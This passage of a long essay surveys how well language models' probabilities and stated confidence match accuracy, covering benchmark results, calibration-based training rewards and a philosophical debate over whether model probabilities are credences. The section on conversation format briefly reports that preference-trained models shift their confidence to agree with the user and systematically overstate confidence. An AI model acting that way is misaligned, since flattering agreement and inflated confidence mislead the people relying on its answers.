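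A model's own writing can also become a new kind of data, because each token it draws joins the context, which may eventually look unlike anything a person would write. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compare the entropy of a model's generated text with its log loss on human text. The two are equal for a model that gives the true probabilities. Earlier researchers had found that as generated text gets longer, its entropy per token rises and its quality falls. Cao and colleagues measured models with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, and found that the gap between entropy and log loss accumulated at about the same rate in larger models as in smaller ones. They prove that lowering the entropy without raising the log loss is possible in theory, but the proof assumes a tool that can predict the entropy of text not yet written.

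Finally, the guarantee lapses when developers continue training on a different objective. Suppose that post-training gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a certain kind of question, the model's first candidate is right 60% of the time and its second 40% of the time. If it draws the first candidate with probability p, its expected reward is

0.6p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

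The expected reward is highest at p = 1, where p is the probability the model gives the first candidate. Training on the reward therefore pushes p towards 100%, although that candidate is still right only 60% of the time. Log loss would have kept p at 60%.

Kalai and colleagues add that most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing never has a lower expected score than admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a stated confidence threshold. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. This would reward a model for distinguishing 85% from 95%, but a single threshold would not reward it for distinguishing 91% from 99%.

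## How well calibrated are language models when measured?

Early studies often used multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, where a single token expresses the whole answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported that larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of such questions. They also had a 52-billion-parameter model check its own answers to questions on trivia, arithmetic and programming, and measured its confidence in each answer by the probability of the token "True", which they call P(True). But on multiple-choice questions, both accuracy and calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

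OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model's calibration fell after post-training, a result later researchers have often cited. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises it, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training harms their calibration even when it makes them more accurate. GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

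### Why answers might be calibrated by meaning

The largest study of open-ended questions is by Nakkiran and colleagues, who measure confidence by the share of a model's sampled responses that agree in meaning. A language model shortens the responses and groups those that mean the same, so "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" count as one answer. For mathematics, a simple program usually extracts the final answer instead.

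It isn't obvious why training on tokens would make these shares match accuracy. According to the argument from remapping, a base model is calibrated if no easily learned adjustment of its confidence would lower its log loss. But the model never outputs its confidence in an answer, so it would have to make the adjustment one token at a time as it writes.

Suppose a model must name the capital of Australia. It starts with "Canberra" 40% of the time, with "Sydney" 10% of the time and with "The" the other 50%. Of the responses that start with "The", 60% go on to name Canberra. The total probability of Canberra is therefore 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Suppose also that the model is overconfident, because when it gives an answer 70%, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Over many such questions, it would lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every response in the favoured group by 0.64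 and rescaling, which turns 70% into 60%. To do this token by token, it must give each token the probability

old probability × (0.64g + 1 − g) / (0.64G + 1 − G)

where G is the probability that the response will name Canberra before the model writes the token, and g is that probability afterwards. "Canberra" falls from 40% to 34%, "The" rises from 50% to 52% and "Sydney" rises from 10% to 13%. After "The", the chance of going on to Canberra falls from 60% to 49%.

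The model can make these changes only if it can predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to name Canberra. It doesn't need any information about whether Canberra is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could compute the new token probabilities from G and g. They conclude that a base model should be calibrated by meaning when it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone.

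This gives a prediction for models that answer directly, but not for models that first reason step by step, because a model working through a hard problem usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the work. It also gives no prediction for models trained on rewards or preferences, since the argument depends on log loss.

### Results from over 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and included both base models and post-trained ones. There were four sets of questions:

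- GSM8K, which contains school-level mathematics problems.
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition-level mathematics problems.
- TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions.
- SimpleQA, which contains factual questions chosen because earlier OpenAI models found them hard.

For each question, the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt and drew 50 responses at a temperature of 1. The examples led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then compared the share of responses that gave the most common answer with how often that answer was right, using a smoothed version of expected calibration error. With only 50 responses, the measured share is typically six or seven points off if the answer's true probability is 70%. This error tends to make a well-calibrated model look slightly less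 calibrated than it is.

Nearly all the base models that gave direct answers were well calibrated, whether they answered in a single word or a sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and accuracy had no visible relation to calibration error. Earlier researchers found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so the effect of size may depend on the type of question.

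Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident. Suppose a model attempts a problem 50 times, reaches the right answer 30 times and makes various mistakes the other 20 times. Its most common answer is right, but its confidence, measured as the share of attempts that gave that answer, is only 60%. If this happened on every problem, its accuracy would be 100% and its calibration error 0.4. The underconfidence depends partly on the measure, because accuracy is scored on the most common answer, while 60% is exactly how often a single attempt succeeds. The same base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, so the problems themselves didn't cause the underconfidence.

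Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed explanation more directly. They gave Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes a small set of extra adjustable parameters, which they trained to produce the original model's usual final answers straight from a GSM8K question. When the original model reasoned step by step, the trained copy had to predict its final answer without the reasoning. They then measured how far the copy's distribution of answers was from the original model's. The models whose answers were easy to predict were also the well-calibrated ones. The badly calibrated cases were the ones with step-by-step reasoning and the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

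The test needs no answer key, because the copy only has to match the model's own answers. A researcher could use it to estimate whether a base model will be calibrated on questions that nobody has marked yet. But the evidence for the test so far is a correlation over 15 combinations of model and response style, all on one set of problems.

### What post-training changes

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. With step-by-step reasoning, they were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the harder ones. To find out which part of post-training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral-7B with two post-trained versions. One had been trained further on example responses, which still uses log loss. The other had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour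 the better of two responses. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

This comparison suggests that calibration depends on the training objective, not on whether a model has become an assistant. In the abstract of the conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues claim that instruction-tuning procedures systematically break calibration. Their original abstract made a narrower claim about reinforcement learning, which fits the Mistral comparison better. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) supports the finding about DPO. It compared four versions each of two other models, Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu and Olmo2-7B, and the DPO version of both was the worst calibrated. Temperature scaling improved calibration, and additional training aimed at calibration improved it more.

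However, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for Qwen3. Its post-trained versions had a lower expected calibration error than the base versions at every size, on all three methods the study used to measure confidence. They also had a higher AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 if confidence were assigned at random). These results are consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, which gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards but doesn't rule it out. But they show that post-training doesn't always harm calibration. Post-training covers several procedures, and its effect may depend on the developer and on how researchers measure confidence.

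The format of a conversation can also affect a model's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from a user. It adds that training on human preferences can lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user.

### Stated confidence in frontier models

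Most published figures for the leading models of 2026 measure verbal confidence, which Nakkiran and colleagues did not study. A common source is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test that now has 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. Models answer each question and say how confident they are. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, the calibration figure is a root-mean-square error. A program sorts the answers into bins, squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each, averages the squares and takes the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in expected calibration error.

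When the test first appeared, models typically had less than 10% accuracy and a calibration error above 80 points. By November 2026 the most accurate model on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39 points. Most of that improvement could come from better answers, not from better judgement about them. A model that always says it is 100% confident has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, so its error falls whenever its accuracy rises. The table compares some models on the leaderboard with that extreme:

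| Place by accuracy | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| 2nd | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| 3rd | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| 5th | 44.5% | 51 | 55 |
| 55th (last) | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |

The second model clearly differs from the rest and has the lowest error on the leaderboard. The third model has almost the same accuracy, but its calibration error is close to what it would be if it gave every answer 100% confidence.

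These figures may exaggerate overconfidence for two reasons. First, the organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time had failed it. Like a quiz writer's preference for surprising questions, this could make a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions look overconfident. Second, some of the answer keys are wrong. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised the questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40% to 48% and its calibration error fell from 56 points to 49. On the revised questions alone, its error fell from 74 points to 45. Even so, an error of 49 points is very large.

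A model could have a low calibration error on this test and still make many mistakes. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that got every question wrong would have a calibration error of 0 if it gave each answer 0% confidence.

Models can do much better on easier questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six developers on question answering and asked them to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave 97 of its 123 answers in the basic condition a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence in those averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% were right. It was overconfident in the 20 answers it put between 80 and 89, of which only 65% were right. Over all 123 answers, its expected calibration error with the study's four bins works out at about 0.045. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the top bin, so its stated confidence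 was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. According to the study, models in general routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence and were right far less often than that.

### New problems and new clues

All these questions already had known answers. A harder test is to ask a model about problems that nobody has solved. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) gave a model open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis and compared its stated probability of resolving each one with what happened. The model resolved 9 of the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, or 10%, although its average stated probability was 62%.

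| Stated probability | Conjectures | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time or the 0.09 by always stating the base rate of about 10%. Its stated probabilities still helped distinguish successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.714. Attempting only the 26 conjectures it rated at 70% or higher would have produced six of the nine successes with less than a third of the attempts. With only nine successes, though, the AUROC is uncertain.

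The model's figures were therefore far from its actual success rates but roughly in the right order. People who take hard quizzes show a similar pattern, and we'd expect it if a model had some information about which problems are easier but no experience of how often it succeeds at research.

*GRACE* (2025) tests how confidence changes with evidence by comparing models with human quiz players in a contest that reveals clues one at a time. A team buzzes when it is confident enough to answer, so the decision to buzz serves as a measure of confidence. Even the strongest models it tested were less confident than people when they were right and more confident when they were wrong. On most questions, people who had the correct answer were more than 50% likely to buzz, while models that had it were less than 45% likely to. As more clues appeared, people with the correct answer became more likely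 to buzz, but models with the correct answer became less likely to. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Training calibration back in

Since a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one encourages overconfidence, several groups have tried rewards based on proper scoring rules. The simplest version changes the reward for choosing from a list of options. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which the model draws an option a, with probability p(a), and receives the reward

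c(a) − p(a)

where c(a) is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that option A is right 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and that the model gives A a probability of 70%. Drawing A earns 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 on average, and drawing B earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Training therefore makes A less likely, and it stops when A has 60%.

This works because the expected change follows the Brier score. The standard method changes the model's parameters in proportion to the reward times the slope of ln p(a). Averaged over the options the model might draw, this comes to

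Σ p(a) × (c(a) − p(a)) × slope of ln p(a) = Σ (c(a) − p(a)) × slope of p(a)

which is minus half the slope of Σ (p(a) − c(a))², the Brier score summed over the options. The model gets the same push, on average, as it would from training on the Brier score directly, although it only ever learns whether the option it drew was right.

For open questions, the best-known method is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR, which Damani and colleagues at MIT proposed in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence q. Its reward, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, is

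correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a probability c of being right, the expected reward is

c² − (q − c)²

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving a confidence q equal to c, the chance that the answer is right. Its expected reward is then c², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model gives 60% as its confidence, and only 0.20 if it gives 100%. An answer with a 40% chance earns at most 0.16.

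Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it would not work in the same role. With an honest confidence of 60%, the log loss is 0.673 on average, so the expected reward would be 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073. A model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would earn 0. With the Brier score, the deliberately wrong answer also earns 0, but an honest attempt never earns less than that on average. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues proved their result for a particular class of proper scoring rules.

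The same reward comes out of a different starting point. The penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed depends on a single threshold t, so it gives a model no reason to be precise about its confidence elsewhere. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes this limitation by averaging over all thresholds. Suppose that a model answers whenever its stated confidence q is at least t, and that answering earns 2(1 − t) if it is right and loses 2t if it is wrong. Averaged over every t from 0 to 1, the reward is

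2q × correct − q²

which is equal to the RLCR reward. A model that will face users with every degree of tolerance for error therefore has a reason to state its confidence precisely.

*ConfTuner* (2025) applies the Brier score to the tokens that express confidence. The training loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the available figure closest to its true chance of being right. A model trained to the optimum would output "70%" every time it had a 70% chance of being right, instead of sampling from several figures. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to models that reason at length, using the confidence they express during their reasoning as well as their final figure.

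All of these proofs concern the point where a proper reward is highest. As with log loss, this is where training would end if it went perfectly. A model could also improve its reward by learning its average accuracy on each broad type of question, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones within a type.

### Where the log-loss account holds and where it is silent

The account based on log loss and remapping has done well where it makes predictions. Most of the figures for current assistants fall outside its scope, as the table shows:

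| Signal and type of model | Prediction from log loss | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an option, base model | Calibrated | Good, and better in larger models |
| Share of agreeing answers, base model answering directly | Calibrated | Good at all sizes |
| Share of agreeing answers, base model reasoning step by step | None | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Share of agreeing answers, after further training with log loss | Calibrated | Better than after DPO, in one family |
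| Share of agreeing answers, after training on rewards or preferences | None | Often overconfident |
| Stated confidence, leading assistants | None | Very overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, much better in one model on easier questions |

Even for base models, Nakkiran and colleagues predict calibration only on the most likely answer. They don't expect a model to be calibrated on its whole distribution over answers, because it would have to learn too many remappings to correct every possible set of probabilities.

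The account also holds only for questions like those in the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would expect a different result on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They did not run that test.

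## Does training on log loss give a model's probabilities the function of credences?

Training on log loss helps to explain why a base model's probabilities often match frequencies. Another argument goes from the same training to credences without relying on calibration. If training selects a model's probabilities for their accuracy, then accuracy is what they are for, and perhaps any state that exists to be accurate by degrees is a credence. In premises:

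1. A state is a credence if its function is to be accurate, as measured by a proper scoring rule.
2. If a process selects a state for doing something, then doing it is the state's function.
3. Pretraining, in which a base model learns to predict the next token, selects the model's probabilities for their score on log loss, which is a proper scoring rule.
4. Therefore, a pretrained model's probabilities are credences.

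A function in this sense is what something is for. A heart still has the function of pumping blood after it stops beating. A state's functional role, by contrast, depends on what the state does.

### Accuracy and selection

Premise 1 draws on accuracy-first epistemology. Its defenders hold that credences are better the closer they are to the truth, and they try to derive the other rules for credences from that idea. The best-known result is Joyce's proof that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate. Richard Pettigrew defends credal veritism, the view that accuracy is the only fundamental source of value in credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains that the conditions Leitgeb and Pettigrew place on a measure of inaccuracy single out the Brier score, while those of Williams and Pettigrew allow a family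 of proper scoring rules. Allan Gibbard argued in 2008 that concern for truth alone doesn't favour proper rules, and that proper rules suit credences because credences guide action.

These philosophers start with credences and ask what makes them good. Premise 1 goes the other way, from a standard to the kind of state it applies to, so it needs a separate argument. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, offer a similar argument about belief. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, your belief is defective just because it is false, but imagining the same thing is not defective for that reason. So truth as a standard separates beliefs from other states that represent the world. Accuracy might likewise separate credences from other attitudes that come in degrees, since a strong hope for sunshine isn't defective if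 it rains.

Premise 2 comes from selected-effects theories of function, which Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea have used to explain how inner states can represent things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a thing's function on these theories is usually what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) gives the example of a pattern of brain activity in frogs. If the pattern helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, then it has the function of carrying that information in frogs today, and it represents flies. On Shea's version, learning from feedback can also create functions, so the theory could apply to neural networks.

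Philosophers have defended parts of this argument without drawing its conclusion. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein are optimistic that language models represent the world but tentative about whether they have the rich plans of action that beliefs and desires require. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give functions to a model's inner states and so make those states about things in the world. They add that this doesn't show that the model understands anything or has mental properties.

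Those who think a state represents something only if it was selected for a function also accept a surprising consequence. Suppose an untrained network's random parameters happen to be identical to those of a trained model. The two networks give the same answers with the same probabilities, so they are equally well calibrated. But no process selected the untrained network's states for anything, so on this view they have no functions and represent nothing. The trained model could therefore have credences while its duplicate had none. Someone who defines credences by their functional role would find this hard to accept, because the same inputs have the same effects in both networks.

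Premise 3 also needs care, because log loss differs from the measures that accuracy-first philosophers use. Suppose a forecaster gives 100% to each of snow, rain and dry weather. Her Brier score, summed over the three outcomes, is 2, the same as if she had given 100% to a single outcome that didn't happen. Her log loss is 0, because log loss depends only on the probability she gave to what happened. Training on log loss works because softmax already makes the token probabilities sum to 1. So this part of the model's coherence comes from its design, and Joyce's argument doesn't apply to the training score.

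The rules also differ in which errors they penalize most. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) considers a program that gives too low a probability to a case that is in fact high risk. Giving 0.1% instead of 1% makes the program's Brier score worse by less than 2% and its log loss worse by 50%. Programs trained on the two rules would therefore make different compromises if they couldn't reach the true probabilities. But both rules have the same target, so this difference seems too small to decide whether something has credences.

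### Paying for honesty and selecting for accuracy

Scoring rules were originally meant to give people an incentive to report credences they already had. In 1952, the statistician I. J. Good described a way to pay a consultant that gives him a reason to state his real probabilities. In 1956, John McCarthy studied payments that keep a forecaster honest, and Savage developed the theory in 1971.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a version based on the Brier score. If someone states a probability x for a claim, she receives

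1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true, and 1 − x² dollars if it is false.

Suppose her credence is 0.7. By her own lights, she can expect 79 cents if she says 70%, 75 cents if she says 90% and 70 cents if she says 100%. She does best by telling the truth, provided that she wants money and her credences are coherent. The rule can fail if they aren't. As *Scoring rules* points out, the Brier score rewards people with incoherent credences for pretending to have coherent ones. Someone with credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails would minimise

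0.7 × (1 − x)² + 0.6 × x²

by giving heads a probability of about 54%, and by the same reasoning she would give tails 46%.

Training a language model on log loss differs from paying a forecaster according to a proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a language model can't receive a payment, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. A forecaster deciding what to announce also uses her own credences to calculate her expected score. Log loss in training is an average over actual text, and the training algorithm lowers it without using the expectations of the model or anyone else. So the fact that a rule is proper doesn't show that a system trained on it has credences to report.

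A defender can reply that selection can give a model's probabilities this function even if the model has no motive to score well. Suppose a weather company scores a thousand forecasters by log loss and every month replaces those with the worst scores. After some years its forecasts will probably be much more accurate, even though no forecaster knew about the score or wanted a good one. Likewise, natural selection has given a frog's neurons functions even though the neurons don't want anything.

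This reply works as far as the function is concerned. But a payment scheme gives a forecaster a reason to report what she thinks, whereas selection only keeps forecasters whose reports fit the weather. A forecaster who keeps her job may be stating her own credences or copying figures from the rain formula. So the defender can't claim that selection reveals credences behind a model's probabilities. He has to say that the selected state is itself the credence, as premise 1 implies, and the theory of honest reporting doesn't support that claim.

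### The rain formula has the same history

Meteorologists can fit the rain formula by minimising its log loss on past days. The formula's probabilities then have the same sort of history as a language model's, so the argument implies that the formula has credences too.

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of a blog post in which Coelho Mollo and Millière restate their view, raises a similar problem about representation. He mentions PID controllers, which adjust a machine to keep some quantity, such as a car's speed, at a set value. Engineers tune these controllers until they work, so their inner states also have the settings they do because those settings guide behaviour successfully. He asks what makes a language model different.

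One option is to accept that the formula has credences in a thin sense, as McCarthy's thermostat has beliefs. This view improves on the liberal views considered earlier because it makes calibration a standard that the formula can fail to meet. If a programmer carelessly changes the 8 in the formula to a 6, its probabilities will be too high, and we can say that they perform their function badly, as a damaged heart does. But most people who ask whether a language model has credences wouldn't be satisfied to hear that it has them in the same way as a line of arithmetic.

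The other option is to strengthen premise 1 with a condition on use. Millière and Buckner report that naturalistic theories of representation generally require a state to carry information that guides what the system does next, so that changing the state would change the system's behaviour in a fitting way. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise count a state as belief-like only to the extent that the model uses it to work out its output. The formula fails this condition on its own but meets it when connected to the watering device. The argument then implies that the device has a credence about one subject, which is less odd.

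But a language model's token probabilities may also fail the condition on use. During pretraining, a program computes the probabilities for the next token, scores them and moves on to the token that actually comes next in the text, regardless of the probabilities. Nothing in the network uses them, and when the model writes, they serve only as the odds for a random draw. By contrast, later layers use the states in earlier layers throughout training, and the algorithm adjusts those states according to how that use affects the loss. With a condition on use, the argument is therefore more likely to work for the inner states than for the output probabilities, but it still has to show that training selects the inner states for being accurate about the world.

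### A popular falsehood

The Great Wall of China is not visible to the naked eye from the Moon. Suppose that 70% of the texts that ask whether it is visible from there answer "yes" and 30% answer "no". If nothing else in the text helps to predict the answer, an ideal predictor gives "yes" a probability of 70%. Its expected log loss is 0.611 nats, the lowest possible. A model that gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 99% would have an expected loss of 3.23 nats, so training would raise the probability it gives to the false answer.

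The ideal predictor gives "yes" a probability of 70%, and "yes" comes next 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated about text. Now suppose there are many questions like this, and the true answer is always the one it gives 30%. Its likeliest answer is then always wrong. Better training can't help, because no predictor could have a lower expected log loss.

Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs. They allow that its inner states may represent the world, and that it may even build a model of the world to help it predict. But those states only need to help predict the text, so a simpler but false picture of the world would be better for this purpose if it predicted the text better. On this view, a person who is 70% confident that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon has a credence that is far from the truth, while a predictor that gives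 the same claim 70% isn't wrong by its own standard.

A defender might reply that the model has credences about text. "The next word here is 'yes'" is a proposition, and 0.7 is an accurate credence in it. This also answers Keeling and Street's complaint that output probabilities belong to tokens while credences belong to propositions. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* reaches the related conclusion that the inner states of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together. Millière and Buckner discuss Stoljar and Zhang's argument that language models can't think about the world outside language, but that argument leaves open the possibility that they think about words.

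This reply defends the conclusion only for credences about words, whereas most people who wonder about a model's credences want to know how confident it is that the Wall is visible. The two can differ if the model can tell what kind of text it is continuing. Suppose that three quarters of the texts are forum posts, 90% of which say "yes", and one quarter are reference works, 10% of which say "yes". Overall, 70% still say "yes", but an ideal predictor now gives "yes" 90% in a forum post and 10% in a reference work. Someone who knew the facts about the Wall and the habits of forum users could give the same two figures without changing her mind about the Wall.

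Researchers therefore need some way to get from words to claims. Hofweber and colleagues suggest asking "Is it the case that p?" and calculating

credence in p = A / (A + D),

where A is the total probability of all the ways to agree and D is the total probability of all the ways to disagree. If A is 0.56 and D is 0.24, and the remaining 0.2 goes to evasive replies, the credence is 0.7. They offer this as a measure of how strongly a model believes something, on the assumption that it has beliefs. Applied to the ideal predictor, the formula would only turn the popularity of a falsehood into a number that looks like a credence in it.

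The defender might also say that popular falsehoods are rare and most factual text is accurate enough. Whether this helps depends on why the model is uncertain. Suppose it is uncertain because writers disagree, and that on every yes-or-no question 70% of texts give the right answer. An ideal predictor of text would then give its likeliest answer a probability of 70% every time and be right every time, so it would be badly underconfident about the truth. If the 70% majority were instead wrong on three questions in ten, the predictor would be calibrated about the truth, but only by coincidence.

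Suppose writers agree about where a minor poet was born, but the model doesn't remember what they wrote. It can infer from her surname that about 70% of poets like her were born in Wales, so it gives Wales a probability of 70%. If the texts are right about these poets' birthplaces, that probability is calibrated about the poets as well as about the text. This may be why base models do well on trivia questions, about which reliable texts mostly agree. The worked examples that Nakkiran and colleagues put in their prompts may help too, because right answers early in a text make right answers later more likely.

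A model's probabilities may track the truth without having the function of tracking it. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish training on text that happens to be true from training on text developers chose because it is true. In their view, only deliberate choice could make truth part of the function of the model's states.

That may be too strict, since nobody designed the frog. Its detector responds to small dark moving things, and natural selection kept it because enough of them were flies. A selected-effects theory requires that the truth helped to explain the success. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it sometimes does, because each situation can be described in many ways, and a network can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, which was trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the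 board game Othello. Its internal activity came to encode which squares held the current player's pieces, which held the opponent's and which were empty. When researchers changed the encoding of a square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

Herrmann and Levinstein defend the general possibility that training can produce beliefs by comparing it to evolution. Evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, but people still track the truth in some areas because doing so helped. If serving some further goal were enough to show that a state isn't a belief, as Hofweber and colleagues' argument might seem to suggest, people wouldn't have beliefs either.

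Critics reply that text is a poor substitute for the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who write and rate text, who can easily distort those truths. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) objects that selected-effects theories became credible by explaining animals without language, whose functions include feeding and fleeing. He thinks the theories lose their explanatory force when applied to systems selected for using language adequately.

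These replies don't rescue the original argument, because they concern inner states that track facts, whereas its premises were about output probabilities. But they leave open the possibility that some inner states have the function of tracking the truth in areas where the truth helps to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this only in limited areas. A board game has fixed rules and a definite state after every move, unlike most writing. Where a falsehood is more popular than the truth, an inner state that tracked only popularity would predict the answer at least as well as one that tracked the facts.

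### When later training changes the score

Most people use models that developers have trained further. Post-training that simply rewards right answers selects a model's probabilities for earning reward, and log loss no longer shapes them. Evolution also changes functions, as when wings that were for flying in penguins' ancestors came to be for swimming in penguins. Philosophers such as Peter Godfrey-Smith, who tie a trait's function to recent selection, could say that post-training likewise changes the function of a model's probabilities.

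The probabilities may keep their old function after post-training, because post-training starts from the pretrained network and often limits how far it can change. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that preference training by DPO includes such a limit. Perhaps the probabilities then have two functions, which would make them hard to interpret. Hofweber and colleagues describe this problem for coherence. Suppose a model is trained on inconsistent text and later trained to be truthful. If it gives inconsistent answers, it may be failing to be rational or succeeding at reproducing its training text. Likewise, a 70% probability for a popular falsehood might be an inaccurate credence or an accurate prediction of text.

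Post-training might also supply what pretraining lacks, a standard of success that depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank pairs of responses only by truthfulness. Training a model on these rankings selects its inner states for helping it say true things. Hofweber and colleagues also think that training for truthfulness can turn a model's representations into beliefs.

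Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should determine whether a model's states are about things, since pretraining accounts for most of what makes models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive output and meaning are separate matters, since simple animals have states that are about things and a very capable system might not. Their answer seems right, but it doesn't remove the worry that human judges reward what they believe, which may be false. Because of this worry, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that our own senses raise a similar question, since we might say that they connect us only to how things appear.

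Training a model on rankings of responses by truthfulness isn't enough to give it credences by the argument from function, because this rewards true statements but doesn't reward being 70% confident when 70% is appropriate. Pretraining uses a proper scoring rule, which does reward appropriate degrees of confidence, but the rule scores predictions of text. For the argument to work, training would have to apply a proper scoring rule to whether claims are true.

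A different account of function would make the training history irrelevant. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a system's functions depend on what people design, deploy or use it for. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. Its parts have the function of contributing to this in whatever way they do, even if nobody knows how they work. For example, Roman concrete resisted seawater because of minerals that the Romans knew nothing about, but those minerals had the function of forming strong structures. On this account, a model's inner states could have the function of tracking the truth because users want true answers. But that function would not come from training on log loss, and the rain formula would acquire a similar one as soon as somebody relied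 on it.

The argument best fits training that uses the Brier score to reward a model for the confidence it states in its own answers, as RLCR does. This training selects the stated figures for how accurately they predict whether the answers are right, to the extent that the answer key is reliable. The premises therefore apply more directly to these figures than to token probabilities. But the premises apply just as well to a small separate network that developers train in the same way to print a confidence figure beside each answer, even if the model that writes the answers never receives that figure.

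## What would make calibration good evidence of credence?

A model that had a credence in each of its answers could be well calibrated, but so could a separate network that prints a confidence figure beside each answer. Good calibration could also come from training on log loss, from an engineer choosing a temperature that improves calibration, or from the model copying well-calibrated people. Calibration is therefore good evidence of credences only if it would be less likely under these other explanations than if the model had credences.

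### Measuring a credence or eliciting a probability

Some researchers don't need to choose between the explanations. Someone who wants to know how far to trust a model's medical answers needs probabilities that match how often those answers are correct, whatever the probabilities correspond to inside the model. Keeling and Street distinguish eliciting a useful probability from measuring a credence that the model already has.

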